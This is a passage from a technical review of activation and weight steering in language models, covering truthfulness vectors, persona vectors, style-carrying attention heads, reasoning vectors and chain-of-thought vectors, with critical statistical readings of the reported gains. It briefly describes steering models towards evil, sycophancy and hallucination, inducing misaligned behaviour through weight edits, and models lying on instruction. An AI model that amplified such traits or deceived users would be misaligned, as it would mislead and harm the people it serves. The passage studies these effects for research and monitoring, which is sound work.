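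The choice of direction clearly mattered. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, with the strength tuned separately for each direction, the plain model scored 30.5%, random vectors 31.2%, the direction each classifier had learned 34.8%, and the difference between averages 42.3%. Zou and colleagues also found that a direction can be good for detecting a property but poor for steering it. When they studied how models represent the desirability of a situation, logistic regression gave the direction that classified best, but adding or removing it barely changed the model's behaviour.

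Some of the gain in truthfulness probably comes from caution. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, the model answered "I have no comment" to more questions. Dividing the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by the truthfulness score gives a rough estimate of informativeness, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from about 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B. On multiple-choice questions, where the model cannot decline, steering raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Caution can't explain the whole gain, because the combined score also rose and Alpaca became much more truthful with almost no loss of informativeness.

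The same vectors, without further tuning, also raised the model's score on the MMLU exam from 35.7% to 40.2% and brought smaller gains on two sets of trivia and search questions. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on MMLU to its similarity to TruthfulQA. These models date from 2023 and the scores are low by today's standards, but this is an early case of a fixed vector raising accuracy, without adding new knowledge, on questions that weren't used to make it.

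### Persona vectors and their cost

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors built from a description of a personality trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe and use the pipeline in *Steering at the Source*. It starts with 20 questions likely to reveal the trait and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers every question under every prompt, giving 200 answers. The vector is the average activation over answers given under the encouraging prompts minus the average over those given under the discouraging prompts.

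A CAA vector comes from a single answer letter, while a persona vector averages over every token of a reply that the model wrote, so it captures whatever persists through the reply. Making persona vectors takes little human work. Izawa and colleagues used existing prompts for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour, and had GPT-5 write prompts for two more traits, passion and a chronic helplessness that they label "loser".

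To measure steering, the researchers had the model answer 20 new questions under each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and gave it another score for coherence, and the researchers checked that human ratings agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's. To monitor a trait, one can take the dot product of an activation with the persona vector instead of adding the vector, as in the honesty detector.

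Steering towards a trait worked, but beyond a certain strength the text became incoherent. Coherence fell at lower strengths and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on the standard MMLU test moved by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies no longer made sense. Perplexity did not predict the loss of coherence either, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only at higher strengths.

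One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer requires very little text, so there are few points at which the reasoning can go wrong. A chain of thought may run to hundreds of tokens, and steering adds the same vector at each one. A stable exam score is therefore weak evidence that a vector leaves reasoning unharmed.

### Three heads for style

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from where they were adding the vector. The residual stream at a given layer contains the output of all earlier layers, so a vector extracted there includes a good deal that is unrelated to the trait. So they looked for the place where the trait first appears.

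Researchers computed persona vectors before and after each component of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared their directions. In both models, the direction changed sharply at one attention layer and changed little after that. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its own contribution to the trait and the combined contribution of all the layer's heads. In each model, the same three heads, which the researchers call style modulation heads, scored highest for every trait: heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama.

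A causal test zeroed the output of high-scoring heads in Qwen while a system prompt asked for the trait. The trait faded quickly, and removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed level.

The researchers compared steering methods on both trait score and coherence. For each level of coherence from 80 upwards, they found the highest trait score a method could reach without dropping below that level, then averaged these scores. For humour in Qwen, steering the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8, steering it just after the attention step scored 29.6, and steering only the three heads scored 60.7. Across six traits, each amplified and suppressed, steering only the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

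The exceptions came when the researchers amplified evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, while steering the heads scored 38.5. Amplifying harmful traits through the heads also sometimes reduced performance on MMLU and instruction following more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful responses involve more than style and partly overlap with the circuits for factual reasoning. They found similar heads in two larger models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, but these heads were spread over several layers.

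They speculate that styles of reasoning may also have their own heads. That is possible, but their removal test is a reason for caution. If removing the heads for style leaves exam scores unchanged, style and knowledge are largely separate in these models, and success in steering one is weak evidence that the other can be steered. Li and colleagues had also found that steering a chosen set of heads worked better than steering all of them (42.3% against 35.4% on the main score), so honesty may also be concentrated in certain heads, though in 48 instead of three.

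### Hundreds of concepts in larger models

The broadest study is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026. It covered 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News lists as fears (of marriage, insects or buttons, for example), experts (such as a medievalist or a social influencer), moods, favourite places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. Identifying a concept and steering towards it needed less than a minute on a single graphics processor and fewer than 500 training samples, according to UC San Diego's article *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

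An earlier version of the method appears in a preprint by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), *Aggregate and conquer*. At every layer, they fit a nonlinear predictor f that estimates from an activation x whether the text involves the concept. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which a small change to x would change that estimate fastest. From the gradients over n training examples they build the matrix

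M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. M is built from each gradient multiplied by itself, so opposite gradients don't cancel. If two examples have gradients (2,0) and (−2,0), their average is zero, but the top eigenvector of M still lies along the first axis. The procedure then refits the predictor, giving more weight to distances along the directions to which it was most sensitive, and repeats. To steer, the researchers add a concept vector at every layer. They report that this worked for some concepts on which earlier contrastive methods failed.

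The *Science* paper reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable." The truth direction in Llama 2 suggests that this may be because a steering vector has more to bring out in a model that has learned a concept more thoroughly. That direction was most accurate in the largest of the three models, even though that model's standard score was the lowest. However, newer models also differ from older ones in their training, and a concept that is hard to steer in a small model may only need a better way of extracting the vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses five extraction methods, from a plain difference of averages to the predictor just described.

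Most of the 512 concepts concern manner or subject matter. UC San Diego also reports that steering improved the translation of Python code into C++, which is closer to a skill. Since the models could already write code, steering probably elicited an existing ability here too. A vector for C++ may help mainly by keeping the model writing in C++.

### Editing the weights instead

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, examines whether the same contrast works better in the weights. The method, contrastive weight steering, trains two copies of a model on narrow data, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction, and adding a multiple of it to the original model's weights strengthens the behaviour.

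In tests on sycophancy and on inducing misaligned behaviour, the researchers found that weight steering often generalised further than activation steering. It could control behaviour on inputs unlike the training data at greater strengths before the model's general abilities suffered. For sycophancy, the difference was clearer in the content of the answers than in their tone. The researchers mainly compared weight steering with one form of activation steering, persona vectors, so the result does not rule out that a better vector would narrow the gap.

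Weight edits might have the advantage over adding a fixed vector because their effect depends on the input. If part of a layer computes Wx from an input x, adding αv changes the result by αv for every x, while changing W to W + λD adds λDx. A weight edit can therefore have a large effect on one token and almost none on the next. The contrast vectors that raised TruthfulQA scores could also vary with the input, and they too did much better than a fixed vector.

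### Whether honesty works like tone

In most of these experiments, the model already showed the trait when asked. To build a persona vector, for example, researchers prompt the model to be evil or funny and compute the average difference in its activations when it complies. The vector then brings out the trait without the prompt, so by construction it elicits something the model could already do. The trait is also visible in almost any passage the model writes, so a judge can rate how funny a few sentences are without knowing anything about the model or the question.

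Honesty meets the first condition, because Llama 2 Chat will lie when told to, and instructions to lie and to be honest produce clearly different activations. Unlike tone, honesty doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't be judged from the text alone. A model could write the same sentence about Everest if it were sincere, or if it had a false belief and were trying to deceive. An answer key is enough to judge whether the sentence is true, but judging whether it is honest also requires knowing what the model believes, and the evidence for that comes from the same kind of activations that the steering vector changes.

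Reading beliefs from activations is less reliable than the best scores suggest. Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.0% of the time when asked directly whether answers in a test set contained hallucinations, while a detector that Beaglehole and colleagues trained on its activations reached 93.8%. But they had trained the detector on labelled examples of the same kind. When they applied the directions it had found to more general text, the best version scored 84.6%, compared with 76.8% for the model itself. The lead was smaller, so part of what the detector had learned was probably specific to the first dataset.

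Still, adding a constant vector can improve a model's honesty as well as change its manner. On any question, it can make the model favour the answer it internally represents as true, while the facts still come from the weights. A vector might help with mathematics in the same way when a model works out the right result but writes something else. Zou and colleagues distinguish such failures from failures of capability, in which the model reports a belief that is wrong. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 at every layer, an honesty vector can't bring out the correct answer, 408, because the model never computed it.

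## Vectors built from correct and incorrect solutions

An honesty vector can help only where a model has already worked out the right answer. To improve the reasoning itself, the natural step is to build a vector the same way, but from examples of good and bad reasoning instead of honest and dishonest instructions. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich tried this in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025). They used three small open models, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to test whether reasoning has a direction in the residual stream, as sentiment does.

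### The trouble with bad examples

Examples of good reasoning are easy to collect, because one can take the problems that the model solves. It is much less clear what to subtract from them. Højer and colleagues considered three kinds of bad example:

- The model gives a wrong answer because the prompt asks for one. The researchers found in testing that this worked poorly, and point out that a model following such an instruction may be reasoning well. It may even need the right answer in order to avoid it.
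- The model tries to answer and gets it wrong. Some of these answers only look wrong. If the expected ending of "John gave the groceries to" is Mary and the model writes Carl, the sentence still makes sense.
- A string of 75 random characters stands in for bad reasoning. The researchers admit that this isn't a natural contrast, but it worked better than using the average activation over good examples with nothing subtracted.

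They then tested the second and third kinds, and in both cases the vector captures much besides reasoning. If the model attempts each problem only once, a right answer and a wrong one must come from different problems. The solved problems are probably easier, so the vector may partly point from hard problems to easy ones. Sampling each problem several times and pairing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove that difference, although the errors would still vary from problem to problem. With random characters, the vector includes everything that distinguishes a maths question from gibberish, such as English words, grammar and layout.

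### Three tasks, from names to word problems

Højer and colleagues used three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the model has to supply a name. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", it should continue with "Mary". The second task comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. In one puzzle, the model is told that mice are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and it has to say what Gertrude is afraid of. The third task is GSM8K. They had 2,000 examples for each of four versions of the name task, 2,000 bAbI puzzles and 400 GSM8K prompts.

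For each example, they recorded the activation at the last token. They applied PCA to the differences between good and bad examples to get one vector per layer, but steered with only the middle layer's vector.

The paper shows accuracy as curves and describes the gains in words. On the name task, both Pythia models improved slightly. In the larger one, a vector made from one order of the names helped mostly when the names came in the other order. The researchers suggest that the vector encoded the position of the right name, which is much less than an ability to infer it. Mistral improved on both bAbI and GSM8K. Neither Pythia model did well enough on those tasks to be worth steering, so the result on mathematics comes from Mistral alone.

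Two of its GSM8K answers show what changed. One problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The unsteered model added 2 and ½ to get 2.5. The steered model first wrote that half of 2 is 1, and reached the correct total of 3. In the other problem, a candle burns from 1:00 to 5:00, which the unsteered model counted as five hours and the steered model correctly counted as four. Steering could also cause errors. With a coefficient of 3, Mistral took 30% off 180 and got 120 instead of 126, in a problem it had solved without steering.

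The researchers also measured how far steering shifted the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They expected it to grow in proportion to the coefficient α. On the name task in Pythia-2.8B and on bAbI in Mistral, it grew with the square of α. Any vector should produce this pattern near α = 0. The divergence is at its minimum there, so it has no slope, and the first term that remains is

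D(α) ≈ ½cα²

where c depends on the vector and the text. The curve therefore can't tell a reasoning vector from an arbitrary one. They also expected the model to become more certain as its accuracy rose, but on bAbI it became slightly less certain.

### A direction for reasoning, or just a push

Two results make the GSM8K gain hard to interpret. The gain came with a negative coefficient (−2.6 in the printed examples), which seems to mean steering away from good reasoning. Also, a vector made from the bAbI puzzles raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as the vector made from GSM8K, and the GSM8K vector helped on bAbI too.

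The minus sign is arbitrary if the code used by Højer and colleagues follows the formula they give. That formula omits two steps that Zou and colleagues added to PCA for honesty: flipping every other difference and labelling the ends of the axis. Without them, the vector may also mark the axis along which the pairs differ most from one another, instead of the contrast between good and bad.

Højer and colleagues interpret the results of exchanging vectors between bAbI and GSM8K as evidence that the vector captures something common to both kinds of reasoning. If so, the two tasks' vectors should point in similar directions, one sign should help while the other hurts, and a random vector of the same length should have little effect. But a generic disturbance would also sometimes help on both tasks, because it would change some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.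 In that case, the vector's sign and source would matter little, and a random vector would do about as well. The paper reports neither a random-vector control nor the angle between the two vectors. Subtracting activations for random characters isn't a substitute for that control, because the other half of each pair is still a real problem.

The size of the added vector makes a disturbance more plausible. The researchers scaled their PCA vectors to the length of the activations, so a coefficient of −2.6 adds a vector 2.6 times as long as a typical activation. They tried coefficients from −3 to 3 on Mistral and described the GSM8K curve as jagged.

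Such a search can produce a gain by luck. Suppose the test has 80 problems and the model has an even chance on 20 of them. The number of those 20 it gets right has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Neighbouring coefficients will give similar results, so suppose the search amounts to only ten independent runs. The best of the ten would beat the average by about 3.4 problems, or 4.3 percentage points, even if the vector did nothing useful. The experiment shows that steering can change Mistral's solutions without making its text incoherent, but it does not establish that reasoning corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

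### The style recipe on competition problems

RealControlBench, which Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, is a closer test of the style recipe on mathematics. Each of their 160 contrast pairs holds two solutions to the same MATH-500 problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the positive solution, which the researchers kept only if its answer was correct. The negative solution is the steered model's own attempt.

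This avoids pairing different problems, but the two solutions in each pair now come from different models. The researchers also did not check that the model's own attempts were wrong. Qwen3-8B solves 81% of the held-out problems unaided. If the problems used for extraction were about as hard, roughly 130 of Qwen's 160 pairs consist of two correct solutions, and the vector must mostly point from Qwen's way of writing mathematics to GPT-5.1's.

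Cai and colleagues tested each vector on the 280 held-out MATH-500 problems and on two American school competitions, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and the harder AIME 2024 (30 problems). They adjusted nothing for the competitions. Each cell gives the percentage correct on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 81.4 / 60.0 / 10.0 | 48.6 / 25.0 / 6.7 | 50.4 / 12.5 / 0 |
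| Prompt | 79.3 / 57.5 / 20.0 | 52.1 / 22.5 / 6.7 | 47.9 / 7.5 / 0 |
| CAA | 83.9 / 60.0 / 10.0 | 46.1 / 30.0 / 10.0 | 50.4 / 12.5 / 0 |
| PCA on activations | 83.9 / 60.0 / 23.3 | 48.9 / 27.5 / 10.0 | 51.1 / 12.5 / 0 |
| PCA on paired differences | 82.9 / 60.0 / 26.7 | 49.6 / 35.0 / 3.3 | 49.6 / 15.0 / 0 |
| Classifier direction | 84.3 / 60.0 / 16.7 | 51.8 / 27.5 / 3.3 | 51.1 / 12.5 / 0 |
| Selected attention heads | 83.2 / 57.5 / 23.3 | 47.5 / 30.0 / 3.3 | 50.7 / 15.0 / 0 |
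| Sparse autoencoder | not tested | not tested | 49.6 / 12.5 / 0 |

CAA raised the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points on Qwen, lowered it by 2.5 on Llama and left it unchanged on Gemma. Steering along the direction of a trained classifier was the best or joint best steering method on MATH-500 for all three models, although such directions had steered relatively poorly in the early work on honesty. No MATH-500 gain is much larger than the standard error, which is about 2.3 points for Qwen and 3 for the other two.

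The rise on AIME from 10% to 26.7% means the model solved eight problems instead of three. Even if steering gained five problems and lost none, five coin tosses would all land the same way about 6% of the time, and this is the best result from five methods. With the prompt alone, the model solved six. The same kind of vector lowered Llama's AIME score from two problems to one. Gemma solved none of the 30 problems under any method, so its results give no sign that steering added an ability. The benchmark's list of baselines doesn't include a random vector.

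Cai and colleagues also tested the recipe on simpler instructions, which helps show what a fixed vector can carry. They extracted vectors from prompts with and without an instruction, then steered the models with those vectors instead of giving the instruction. With the main vector methods, the models answered sensibly and entirely in lower case between 79% and 89.5% of the time. No steering method made a model end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", although asking for it worked at least 91.5% of the time. Lower case, like tone, applies throughout an answer, while a set sentence, like a step in a calculation, needs particular words at a particular point.

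A separate test used vectors meant only to shorten solutions. GPT-5.1 wrote a long and a short version of the same correct derivation for 64 problems, so the pairs differ in little besides length. On Llama, CAA shortened the reasoning by 19%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting for brevity shortened it by 30% and lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Evidently, even closely matched pairs can produce a vector that harms mathematical ability.

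### Reasoning questions against recall questions

One way to avoid needing a negative example is to contrast kinds of question instead of good and bad answers. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) subtracted the mean activation over questions that need only memory from the mean over questions that need reasoning. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They call the difference a linear reasoning feature and suggest that it switches the model between working out an answer and recalling one.

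The researchers had GPT-4o give each question in MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, a reasoning score from 0 to 1, and used the scores to sort the questions into two groups. The activations of four base models separated the two groups well. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position along the vector had a rank correlation of 0.84 with its score. The same vector also separated GSM8K and its translations into ten languages from trivia questions and Chinese humanities questions.

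Separating two groups is a weak test of whether steering will work, though. In RealControlBench, activations in 650 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads perfectly separated prompts that asked for "Hope this helps!" from those that didn't, yet steering through 48 chosen heads never produced the sentence. Hong and colleagues' steering results are therefore more important. They tuned the coefficient on validation data, then steered towards reasoning for reasoning questions and away from it for recall questions. Each cell gives accuracy before and after steering.

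| Base model | GSM8K | GSM8K, translated | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

This is better evidence for a direction than the Mistral experiment, because here the sign of the coefficient had the expected effect. Raising the coefficient above zero improved accuracy on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems that vary the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K templates. Lowering it below zero improved accuracy on the recall questions and reduced accuracy on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorised GSM8K and could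 fall back on recall when steering suppressed reasoning. All these effects occurred at coefficients between −0.10 and 0.15, which are small fractions of the difference between the two groups. In three of the four model families, the instruction-tuned version behaved much like the base model, which suggests that pre-training had already produced the direction.

It is less clear that the direction represents reasoning. Under its scoring instructions, GPT-4o adds 0.5 to a question's score if the question contains numerical values or percentages, adds another 0.3 for each step of calculation, and subtracts 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in a science textbook. The instructions include a legal question that needs several steps of argument as an example scoring 0.35, which counts as recall. The vector may therefore largely represent the presence of numbers. Three of the researchers scored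 100 questions by hand and agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show what the score measures.

The gains on mathematics are also uneven. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of these scores is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 points. Llama's gain of 4.1 points is well above that, but the other three gains, of 0.8 to 1.6 points, are not. Some of the much larger gains on MMLU-Pro may come from models finishing more of their answers within the 200-token limit. The paper does not report how many answers were finished or how well a random vector performed.

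Hong and colleagues collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong and whose position along the vector disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but this result needs a correction for selection. Accuracy could not fall, because the questions were chosen from those the model had failed. If steering only disturbed the model into guessing again among ten options, about 10% of its answers would be right. A fair comparison would also include the questions with the same mismatch that the model had answered correctly, and count how many of those it got wrong after steering.

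The researchers acknowledge that they worked mostly with problems that have short answers. They leave open whether the direction would improve a long chain of thought.

### Taking the content out of a syllogism

The cleanest contrast pairs come from formal logic, where two arguments can share a structure and a right answer but differ in everything else. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. Language models, like people, tend to judge syllogisms by whether the conclusion is believable. For example, models often accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. They also reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

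For 2,780 English syllogisms, Maraia and colleagues wrote a twin that replaced the nouns with letters, as in "all X need Y". The activations on the lettered version serve as the target. Their intervention isn't a fixed vector, however. At each of several middle layers they trained a small neural network, which they call an Abstractor, to predict the lettered activation â from the ordinary one. The model reads each syllogism twice. After the first reading, the Abstractors compute their predictions, and during the second reading the activation a at every token of the syllogism becomes

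a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ

where β grows from the start of the syllogism to its end. Both the direction and the size of the change depend on the input.

The main score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between items where logic and plausibility agree and items where they conflict. A model that gets 98% right when they agree and 62% when they conflict has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 36 points and a score of 0.80 × 0.64, or 51%. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the average score on English rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Mistral-7B went from 30.2 to 96.1. The penalty makes these gains larger than the gains in accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, gained about 45 points on the main score but 15 in accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step gave an average score of 72.0, and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights gave 95.9, though the researchers ran these comparisons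 on only part of the data.

The Abstractors also worked in languages that were not in their own training data, so what they learned was not tied to English wording. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 across six languages that are common in language models' training data, including Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Maraia and colleagues say the gain was smaller in the second group because steering amplifies patterns a model already has and can't supply knowledge it lacks.

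The language model may not be doing the reasoning. In training, the researchers pulled each prediction towards lettered syllogisms with the same verdict, valid or invalid, and pushed it away from those with the opposite verdict, using only lettered examples that the model had judged correctly. An Abstractor could therefore learn to recognise valid arguments from the activation and write the verdict back into it. The data contain only 24 logical forms, and the researchers balanced the training and test sets by validity but didn't hold any forms out. On English, the steered models were 1.04 to 1.17 times as accurate on ordinary syllogisms as the unsteered models were on lettered ones. This fits the explanation, because if steering only stripped out the content, accuracy on the lettered versions should be about the limit. Testing the Abstractors on forms absent from training would help to settle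 the question.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of reasoning either. On a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, steering lowered accuracy on factual subjects and, to a lesser extent, on abstract algebra and formal logic. Maraia and colleagues note that the method depends on having a reliable abstract version of every example, and ordinary mathematics rarely offers one. Replacing the nouns in a syllogism with letters doesn't change its answer. The robe problem also has the same answer if the robe becomes an X, but not if the 2 bolts become n bolts, because the numbers are part of the reasoning.

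## Vectors built from the presence or absence of a chain of thought

Another way to avoid defining bad reasoning is to compare a model's activations when it works through a problem in steps with its activations when it answers directly. Both answers can be right. The resulting vector should capture the effect of writing out the steps, but it may also capture differences in layout and length.

### Two prompts for the same question

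In the workshop paper *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) gave a model about 300 questions twice, telling it once to think step by step and once to answer immediately. They averaged the activations over tokens and took the mean difference between the two conditions as the steering vector. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) uses a similar pair of prompts, "Let's think step by step" and "The answer is".

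Zhang and Viteri tested adding the vector at every generated token and adding it only once, while the model read the prompt, with a coefficient about 20 times as large. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 73.9% with a step-by-step prompt, 78.3% with repeated steering and 79.2% with the single addition. Across four benchmarks, it averaged 69.8% with the prompt and 71.5% with either form of steering. Mistral 7B Instruct averaged 50.1% with the prompt and 51.2% or 51.4% with steering, depending on the form.

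The paper claims that steering beat the prompt on all four benchmarks for Mistral, but this is true only if one picks the better form of steering for each benchmark. Repeated steering lost to the prompt on GSM8K, and the single addition lost to it on the other mathematics test. The researchers chose layers and coefficients by grid search but don't say on which data.

Their comparison also has no row for the plain model, which matters because models tuned to follow instructions often write out steps unasked. In one of the paper's examples, four schools each send a girls' and a boys' basketball team, and each team has five players and a coach. Unsteered Mistral already worked in steps, so the vector didn't start the chain of thought here. The unsteered model found six people per team but counted only one team per school, and answered 24. Steered Mistral reached the correct total of 48.

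### The identity behind CoT Vectors

*CoT Vectors*, an ICLR conference paper by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), begins with how written reasoning steps affect an attention head. For the token being processed, the head gives every available token a positive weight based on how well the two match, then outputs the weighted average of the vectors those tokens supply.

Take a token of the final answer, and divide the tokens it can draw on into the chain of thought, C, and the rest, R, which is the question and any earlier part of the answer. Let Z_C and Z_R be the total weights of the two groups, and S_C and S_R the weighted averages within each group. The head's output is then

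(Z_R·S_R + Z_C·S_C) / (Z_R + Z_C) = S_R + μ(S_C − S_R), where μ = Z_C / (Z_R + Z_C)

Without the chain of thought, the attention output would be S_R. With it, the output is S_R + μ(S_C − S_R), where μ is the share of attention weight on the chain and S_C is the output from attending to the chain alone. For example, if μ = 0.75, S_R = (2,0) and S_C = (0,4), the output is (2,0) + 0.75 × (−2,4) = (0.5,3).

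The identity is exact for one attention head if nothing else changes. In a whole model, removing the steps also moves the answer closer to the question and changes the answer tokens' own activations after the first layer.

The larger difficulty is that μ and the shift depend on the problem and on the token. In the robe problem from GSM8K, S_C includes whatever the tokens in "half of 2 is 1" supply. For problem i, we can write

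μᵢ(S_C − S_R)ᵢ = m + eᵢ

where m is the average over all problems and eᵢ is what is particular to this one. The eᵢ average to zero by definition, so a single averaged vector keeps m and loses the rest, including the intermediate results. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that m holds a strategy common to problems of the same type. The identity itself gives no support for this, because it would be equally true if the inserted text were a recipe. The case for m has to come from experiments.

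### Extracting the vector and training it

To extract a vector, the researchers run the model on a question, its worked solution and its answer, then on the question and answer alone. They subtract the second run's activations from the first run's at the answer tokens, then average the differences over tokens and problems. Both runs contain the same answer, so the comparison is more tightly controlled than Zhang and Viteri's.

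For the trained version, the model again makes two runs with its weights frozen. In the teacher run, it reads the question, the steps and the answer. In the student run, it reads only the question and the answer, with a vector v added at one layer. Gradient descent adjusts v to reduce

loss = L_align + 0.5·L_answer

L_answer is the usual prediction loss on the correct answer, and is low when the student run gives that answer a high probability. L_align measures how far the student's activations at the answer tokens are from the teacher's. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method to move vectors between models and describes how to calculate L_align. A softmax turns the activation after the model's final normalisation into a probability distribution, and L_align is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution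 and the student's.

On GSM8K, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vector with both terms raised accuracy from 74.6% to 83.5%. Accuracy reached 82.9% with the alignment term alone and 78.4% with the answer term alone. The paper describes both drops as clear, but removing the answer term lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, or six problems on a test of 1,000. Almost all the benefit came from the alignment term, which trains the vector to imitate the activations that follow a worked solution.

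The vectors are made and used under oddly mismatched conditions. Both versions represent the state of a model that has already seen a full solution. At test time, the researchers tell the model to reason step by step and add the vector the whole time the model is writing its solution. The vector therefore has to improve a chain of thought rather than replace one, and training a vector by reward on the model's own solutions would target that more directly.

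### Scores on four benchmarks

The researchers tested two models on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, with MATH split into easier problems (levels 1–3) and harder ones (levels 4–5). They compared the vectors with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to some of them. For Qwen, LoRA trained 10 million numbers, about 2,800 times as many as the vector has. All scores are percentages.

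| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH, easier | MATH, harder | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unsteered | 74.6 | 69.9 | 47.9 | 33.2 | 56.4 |
| Extracted vector | 78.2 | 72.0 | 49.7 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| Trained vector | 83.5 | 71.9 | 50.9 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| LoRA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsteered | 77.4 | 62.0 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 54.6 |
| Extracted vector | 78.6 | 63.2 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 55.8 |
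| Trained vector | 78.2 | 63.8 | 36.4 | 46.2 | 56.2 |
| LoRA | 78.6 | 63.5 | 36.3 | 45.5 | 56.0 |

The vectors beat the unsteered model in every column, but each score is from the best layer, which the researchers apparently chose using the same test problems. Each test has 1,000 problems, so an unsteered score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points. The standard error of a gain can be smaller, because both scores come from the same problems. If a useless vector changes the outcome on 100 problems, the gain has a standard error of 1 point. Qwen has 28 layers, and the best of 28 independent tries with such a vector would beat the unsteered model by about 2 points by chance. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

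Qi and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength on 200 problems and tested on the others. For one small model, steering raised the GSM8K score by 5 points on those 200 problems and lowered it by 0.09 points on the others.

By this standard, none of Llama's gains (0.8 to 1.8 points) is convincing, nor are most of Qwen's. The clear exception is the trained vector's 8.9-point gain on GSM8K, which accounts for more than half of its average improvement. That gain came from the first layer and grew with more training data, from 3.6 points with 100 examples to 8.9 with 3,000, which is hard to explain by luck.

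It is also hard to tell what improved. In one GSM8K example, unsteered Qwen counts bids in an endless loop, but with either vector it finishes with a correct solution. Every answer was limited to 512 tokens, and the paper doesn't report how many answers finished. The unsteered score also depends on the set-up. Qi and colleagues measured 61.5% for the same model on most of the same test set, using a different way of generating answers and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The 13-point gap between the two unsteered scores is larger than any gain from a vector. In another example from the paper, the model solves a problem unaided and both vectors introduce mistakes.

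The vectors' lead over LoRA is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because the researchers tuned the vectors' training for each model and dataset but used the same LoRA settings throughout.

### Whether the missing steps matter

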